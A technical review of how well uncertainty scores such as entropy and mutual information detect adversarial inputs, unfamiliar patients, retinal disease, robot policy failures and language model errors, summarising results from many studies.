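Suppose a network has two classes, the correct class's logit leads by 3 on an ordinary image, and an attacker can move this lead anywhere between 1 and 5. The entropy is 0.191 without an attack, and the attacker can move it anywhere between 0.040 and 0.582. Dividing the logits by 10 raises the entropy without an attack to 0.682 and shrinks the width of the attacker's range from 0.542 to 0.029. The network then appears more cautious and harder to manipulate, but every attack that fooled it before still does. With two classes, the division also leaves the ranking of images by entropy unchanged, so a detector based on entropy would be just as easy to evade.

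Training for high entropy doesn't work much better. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2020) rewarded a CIFAR-10 network for uncertain predictions without training it on attacked images. Its accuracy was 37.5% under a 10-step attack of strength 8/255, but only 5.0% under a 40-step attack. Under the longer attack, adversarial training gave 43.0%, and the two methods together gave 46.0%. Extra entropy therefore helped a little in a network that was already robust, but on its own it mostly made the gradients less useful to an attacker. Images made to fool a different network reduced the entropy-trained network's accuracy to 13.3%, compared with 37.5% for the 10-step attack that used its own gradients.

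The training loss also affects entropy among models of similar robustness. *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) compares standard adversarial training with MART, a variant that weights the training images differently. On CIFAR-10, the two methods had robust accuracies of 47.8% and 48.7%, but MART's predictions on attacked images had clearly higher entropy. Adding an entropy penalty to standard adversarial training lowered the entropy but also reduced accuracy somewhat.

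A model's owner can also raise its uncertainty score on purpose. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes training a network to give almost uniform probabilities on chosen inputs, with a slight preference for the correct class. The predicted labels stay correct, but the high entropy doesn't reflect ambiguous inputs or gaps in what the model has learned.

Average entropy thus depends partly on the training procedure, and an engineer can't use it to predict how many attacks will succeed or whether the successful ones will get the highest scores, as selective prediction requires. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared many adversarial training methods using the same architectures, data augmentation and attacks. Several methods raised robust accuracy but made uncertainty worse at ranking errors above correct predictions. Such a model makes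 fewer mistakes under attack, but a threshold on its uncertainty can let through a larger share of the mistakes that remain.

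## Tests on medical data, robots and language models

Deployed models receive unfamiliar inputs that no benchmark designer or attacker selected, such as the records of a patient admitted under a new hospital protocol. Researchers have tested uncertainty scores in conditions closer to deployment, using hospital records, medical images and robots. Nearly all of these tests are offline, meaning that researchers compute the scores afterwards from stored data and nobody acts on them.

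### Patients missing from the training data

Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, trained models to predict whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using records from their first 48 hours. The MIMIC-III dataset covers 21,139 stays at a Boston hospital, and the eICU dataset covers 38,072 at hospitals across the United States. The researchers summarised each stay in 588 numbers, such as the average heart rate over the last quarter of those 48 hours.

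They then left whole groups of patients out of the training data and checked whether predictive entropy, mutual information or the standard deviation of the predictions was higher for those patients. They chose the groups by sex, ethnicity, diagnosis and type of admission. Every model failed on every group except newborns, whose records differed from the training data in the largest share of features.

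Some of these failures matter more than others. Failing to flag women as unfamiliar does no harm if the model predicts deaths equally well for men and women. The failure on emergency admissions is more worrying. Models trained without any emergency admissions predicted deaths among them with an AUROC of only 0.71 to 0.74, compared with about 0.85 for patients in general, yet the uncertainty scores identified these patients barely as well as guessing.

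In another test, Ulmer and colleagues multiplied one randomly chosen feature by a factor between 10 and 10,000. For most models, the AUROC fell as the factor grew and ended well below 0.5, meaning that they were usually less uncertain about badly corrupted records than about correct ones. Ulmer and Cinà's limit theorem applies directly to such records because most of their features, unlike pixels, have no fixed maximum.

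The exceptions were an anchored ensemble and a variational BNN. The BNN had barely learned the task, with an AUROC of about 0.63 for predicting deaths, and the researchers attribute its varied predictions to underfitting. Both models also did comparatively well at recognising eICU patients after training on MIMIC-III, but not at recognising MIMIC-III patients after training on eICU. Two simple density models, which ignore the predicted outcome, did best in both directions, but they also failed on most of the patient groups.

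Most of these networks had a single hidden layer of 30 to 75 units, so the results might not hold for larger models. Toure and Stephens later trained a larger BNN on MIMIC-III and tested it on newborns. Mutual information reached an AUROC of 0.802, class variance 0.778 and maximum softmax probability 0.688. This is consistent with the older study, because newborns were the one group that Ulmer and colleagues could detect. Toure and Stephens warn that they are comparing scores computed from the same model, and do not claim that any score is a "universally reliable" detector.

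### Retinal images and unequal mistakes

In medicine, some mistakes do far more harm than others. Toure and Stephens pooled 39,970 photographs of retinas from three public datasets and trained a BNN to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. They used four grades, and patients with either of the two most severe need treatment. The network was 80% accurate.

They split their approximation of mutual information into one part per class. They ranked the images by the larger of the two parts for the severe grades to decide which to pass to a doctor. They then measured the miss rate, which is the share of the severe cases not passed on that the network graded as mild or healthy.

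| Score used to pass images to a doctor | Miss rate, averaged over all deferral rates | Miss rate when deferring 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Larger part for the severe grades | 0.285 | 0.302 |
| Mutual information | 0.436 | 0.339 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.604 | 0.401 |
| 1 − maximum probability | 0.639 | 0.439 |
| Summed variance of the severe grades | 0.650 | 0.409 |

The per-class score lowered the average miss rate by about a third compared with mutual information. The gain was smaller at a deferral rate of 20%, where the network still missed 30% of the severe cases it did not defer.

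In the row for predictive entropy, the average is so far above the figure for 20% that the miss rate must rise as the network defers more images. The total number of missed cases can still fall, but the remaining severe cases are increasingly ones that the network confidently calls mild or healthy.

Mutual information also failed to separate dangerous misses from less serious ones. It was 0.024 nats when the network graded the most severe cases as healthy, and 0.027 when it graded them one step too low.

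The comparison somewhat favours the new score, because mutual information doesn't use the knowledge of which grades are dangerous. The test omits an obvious rival that does, the predicted probability of the severe grades. The new score's advantage also depends on how the several predictions are produced. With MC dropout, the per-class score averaged 0.419 and mutual information 0.425, a difference well within the error margins. A more elaborate score, which requires probability to shift between a severe grade and a milder one across the sampled models, did best in that setting, at 0.197.

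Mutual information detected newborns less well when it was restricted to death, the dangerous class. That part alone reached an AUROC of 0.740, while the two parts together reached 0.815. An engineer who knows which mistake to avoid can use a per-class score, but an unfamiliar patient may affect the model's probabilities for any class.

### The same tissue in two kinds of image

*Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) compares ten-band infrared images of prostate tissue with ordinary colour images of the same sections after staining. The researchers trained the same type of network on each set to detect tumours. Accuracy was 76.4% on the infrared images and 83.9% on the stained ones, but it rose to 83.2% when another network reconstructed the stained images from the infrared ones.

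They then rejected the most uncertain images according to each of 11 epistemic scores and checked how well the network's confidence matched its accuracy on the rest. All 11 scores worked worse on the infrared images. Most of the scores measured distances between features, and none was predictive entropy or mutual information.

The cause Oh and colleagues propose would probably affect entropy too. The infrared network relied on the average spectrum of the tissue and hardly used its structure. Removing all spatial detail before training lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on infrared images, but by more than 20 points on stained ones. If unfamiliar tissue differs from ordinary tissue mainly in structure, such a network computes nearly the same features and probabilities for both.

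This study also measured dimension, unlike the studies of hospital records and retinas. The infrared images have about 3.3 times as many input dimensions, but the trained infrared network's features had fewer dimensions, 19.9 against 31.4 by maximum likelihood and 43.8 against 63.3 by TwoNN. Local PCA gave almost the same value for both networks, 17.1 and 17.7. Compressing the ten bands to three did not restore the accuracy, so the number of inputs alone doesn't explain the failure.

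These are dimensions of learned features, not of the images, and the researchers didn't report the uncertainty scores for the compressed images. The results therefore don't test Penrod and colleagues' prediction that the best metric depends on the geometry of the data.

### Uncertainty about a robot's movements

A vision-language-action policy is a neural network that controls a robot. It takes camera images, a written instruction and the robot's current position, and outputs the next several movements. Many recent policies use flow matching, which starts from random noise and moves it step by step along a learned velocity field until it becomes a sequence of movements. The output is continuous, so there are no class probabilities to put into the entropy formula.

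One substitute is action entropy. The policy generates several action sequences from different noise. The researcher then divides the space around the robot's hand into cells and computes the entropy of the positions across them. Like expected entropy, this measures the spread within one model. If half the training demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, action entropy is high even though the policy has learned both routes well.

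Other scores measure disagreement between policies. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, derive a version of pairwise KL from the velocity fields. For two policies with velocities u₁ and u₂,

KL(p₁ ‖ p₂) = ∫₀¹ (s / (1 − s)) · E‖u₁ − u₂‖² ds,

where s runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished movements), and the expectation is over the points that the first policy passes through. The factor s/(1 − s) gives the most weight to differences near the end. They report that this score detected failures with an overall accuracy 8 percentage points higher than existing methods. It requires at least two trained policies, which is expensive for large models.

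Methods that vary only the weights of the last layer need less computation, but one of them, BayesDiff, has a serious flaw. Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Coherent Moment Propagation* that BayesDiff's variance shrinks towards zero as the policy divides the path from noise to movement into more steps.

A simplified case that ignores how the path stretches or shrinks earlier errors shows why. Suppose the uncertain weights change the velocity by an amount with variance σ². Each of T steps has length 1/T, so it adds a variance of σ²/T². BayesDiff treats the steps as independent, which gives a total of σ²/T. But a sampled policy uses the same weights at every step, so its errors all point the same way and add up to a variance of σ². In a two-dimensional example with 100 steps, BayesDiff gave only 1/46 of the correct variance. A threshold chosen with 10 steps would therefore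 raise far fewer alarms with 100 steps, even for the same policy.

### Which scores predict a robot's failures

A robot test can measure whether the robot completed its task, which is closer to what users care about than whether the input was unfamiliar. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) uses 6,000 recorded attempts on LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark that changes household tasks in 12 ways, and 50 attempts by a real robot arm to put a black cup in a box after training with a green one.

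To compute their own score, they added small random changes to a policy's weights and measured the variance of the resulting movements. They compared this score with action entropy, the variance of movements generated from different noise, and a novelty score that measures how unfamiliar the policy's internal features are. The table gives the AUROC for separating failed attempts from successful ones.

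| Test | Success rate | Action entropy | Variance, different noise | Variance, different weights | Novelty of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial tasks, objects moved | 43.8% | 0.837 | 0.943 | 0.961 | 0.815 |
| Object tasks, objects moved | 21.0% | 0.428 | 0.484 | 0.640 | 0.604 |
| Goal tasks, objects look different | 84.8% | 0.951 | 0.856 | 0.892 | 0.732 |
| Long tasks, objects look different | 66.6% | 0.914 | 0.849 | 0.878 | 0.542 |
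| Average of all 12 simulated tests | – | 0.843 | 0.814 | 0.866 | 0.736 |
| Real robot, black cup | 60.0% | 0.716 | 0.803 | 0.862 | 0.948 |

Action entropy's results ranged from worse than chance to the best of the four scores. The novelty score was mediocre on average in simulation but clearly the best on the real robot, perhaps because that robot had only one task, so anything unusual probably mattered.

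Ranking failures above successes also did not guarantee a useful alarm. When the simulated objects in one set of tasks looked different, action entropy had an AUROC of 0.848. Lee and Har set the alarm threshold using only successful attempts under ordinary conditions, as an engineer without examples of failure would have to. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. At that threshold it was 0.537, and chance is 0.5.

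The score based on changed weights also needs careful tuning. On the real robot, its AUROC fell from 0.750 at a change strength of 0.1 to 0.400 at 0.3. Lee and Har chose the strength using 10 recorded failures with the green cup, so their method needs some failure data, although it needs no further training.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) tested two policies, X-VLA and π0.5, on six tasks with real robots, with about 80 attempts per policy and task. It reports the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are correct and recall is the share of failures caught. On a task with a drawer, action entropy scored 0.89 for X-VLA and 0.31 for π0.5. A score that compares overlapping plans made at successive moments worked better for π0.5 (0.72) than for X-VLA (0.18).

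The chance level of this measure equals the share of attempts that fail, so part of the change between policies could come from different failure rates. But both scores were tested on the same attempts by each policy, so failure rates can't explain why the scores' ranking reversed. The choice of score depends on the policy as well as the task.

Other recent results are less favourable to uncertainty. On the RoboTwin-8 benchmark, *ReAP* (2026) reports balanced accuracies between 0.46 and 0.64 for three monitors based on the uncertainty of the robot's actions. *RAFAIL* (2026) argues that such signals indicate deviation rather than failure, so they can raise an alarm over a harmless change in the scene and miss a small but important error in handling an object. Its own method monitors task-relevant relationships between objects. On three tasks with real robots, this method had a balanced accuracy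 of 73.4%, compared with 65.2% for the best competing method.

### Unfamiliar tasks and hard attempts

An uncertainty score can appear to predict failure when it only distinguishes tasks in the policy's training data from tasks outside it. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, using a small policy called SmolVLA on ten simulated household tasks. The training data initially contained demonstrations of only three of these tasks.

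They propose a kernel variance, which is near zero if the policy's internal features for a situation resemble those from the training demonstrations, and near one if they do not. It needs only one policy. They compared it with several earlier scores, including the velocity-field disagreement of Römer and colleagues. The middle column of the table shows, as a rank correlation, how well each score ranked the tasks by failure rate. The last column shows how well each score ranked different starting positions within the same task.

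| Score | Rank correlation with failure across tasks | AUROC for failure within a task |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel variance, image and instruction features | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Kernel variance, movement features | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Velocity-field disagreement | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Action entropy | 0.43 | near or below 0.5 |
| Number of demonstrations (fewest ranked first) | 0.82 | 0.5 by construction |

Counting demonstrations predicted failure across tasks as well as any uncertainty score did. The uncertainty scores can still be useful for a new task, which has no demonstrations to count. Within a task, they predicted failure little better than chance.

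Part of the reason is that the outcomes were noisy. After the policy had received more demonstrations, about 44% of the variance in success came from differences between repeated attempts from the same starting position, which no score computed before an attempt can predict.

When Keller and colleagues deliberately changed the images or instructions within each task, the scores predicted failure better, and the AUROC rose to between 0.75 and 0.79 for the kernel variances and the disagreement score. However, how unfamiliar an input was did not always match how much it harmed performance. Mild image noise raised the novelty of the wrist camera's images without lowering the success rate. Some changes to the scene lowered the success rate by about 40 percentage points, although the kernel variance detected them only moderately well.

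### Recorded attempts and systems in use

Lee and Har used a real robot but computed every score afterwards from stored inputs, so they did not test a working alarm. Seligmann and colleagues also computed the rival scores afterwards, because generating 32 sequences of movements at every step was too slow to keep up with the robot. Keller and colleagues tested only in simulation. None of the three studies measured whether stopping the robot after an alarm would have prevented damage, or how operators respond to false alarms.

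Römer and colleagues came closest to acting on a score. They used disagreement to choose which new demonstrations to collect for three real-robot tasks, and average success rose from 39% to 47% with a fixed number of demonstrations. This is evidence that the score helps direct training, but not that it gives useful warnings.

The medical evidence also comes from offline tests. Researchers computed uncertainty scores for the patients in MIMIC-III and eICU long after their hospital stays, and no doctor received the deferred retinal images. There are very few observations of hospitals or robot operators that rely on these scores every day. Offline tests can't replace such observations, because people may act differently when they see a score.

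### Entropy over tokens and over meanings

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Token entropy is the entropy of this distribution, usually averaged over the answer. Perplexity uses only the probabilities of the tokens that appear in the answer and equals the exponential of their average negative log-probability. For example, a four-token answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has a perplexity of 1.92, compared with 1.11 if all four probabilities are 0.9.

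Both measures depend on wording as well as content. The token with a probability of 0.1 might be a wrong date or an unusual synonym. Semantic entropy is meant to remove this effect. The model answers the same question several times, a second model groups the answers that mean the same thing, and the entropy is computed over the groups.

Suppose a model answers a question about Australia's capital ten times, writing "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" three times and "The capital is Canberra" three times. The entropy over the exact wordings is 1.089 nats, but the entropy over meanings is zero. If the model answers another question with one date five times and a different date five times, both entropies are 0.693 nats. Entropy over wordings therefore ranks the Canberra question as more uncertain, while entropy over meanings ranks the two correctly.

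Semantic entropy fails in the same ways as the predictive entropy of a single classifier. It is zero when a model repeats a common misconception every time. An ambiguous question can also give the same entropy as one the model cannot answer. For example, a model asked when President Roosevelt took office might answer 1901 half the time and 1933 the other half. Both answers are correct because there were two President Roosevelts, but the entropy is the same as if the model were guessing between two dates. Comparing several models could help here, for the same reason that mutual information can help with a classifier.

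### Instructions in unfamiliar words

Keller and colleagues tested a robot policy that contains a language model, so their experiments also show how scores respond to unusual wording. The policy succeeded 79% of the time with ordinary instructions, 27% when synonyms replaced the names of objects, and 13% when the instructions were strongly paraphrased. Velocity-field disagreement separated the paraphrased instructions from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.95, and the instructions with synonyms from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.92.

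It reached 0.97 when pronouns replaced the names of objects, which makes an instruction ambiguous. But the policy had also never seen such instructions in training, so the test can't separate the effect of ambiguity from that of unfamiliarity. Negation, which changes little of an instruction's wording but reverses its meaning, was much harder to detect. When the researchers inserted "do not" into the instruction while the robot was moving, the AUROC was only 0.63 for disagreement and 0.78 for the kernel variance based on movement features.

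Token entropy and perplexity, computed from the policy's language model, did not help predict which tasks would fail. Their rank correlations with failure were −0.09 and −0.14, compared with 0.75 for disagreement. This is probably because SmolVLA generates movements without writing any text, so word probabilities don't directly affect what the robot does.

That result is therefore weak evidence about chatbots, whose token probabilities determine the answer. A good question-answering test would score ambiguous questions separately and include questions about common misconceptions.
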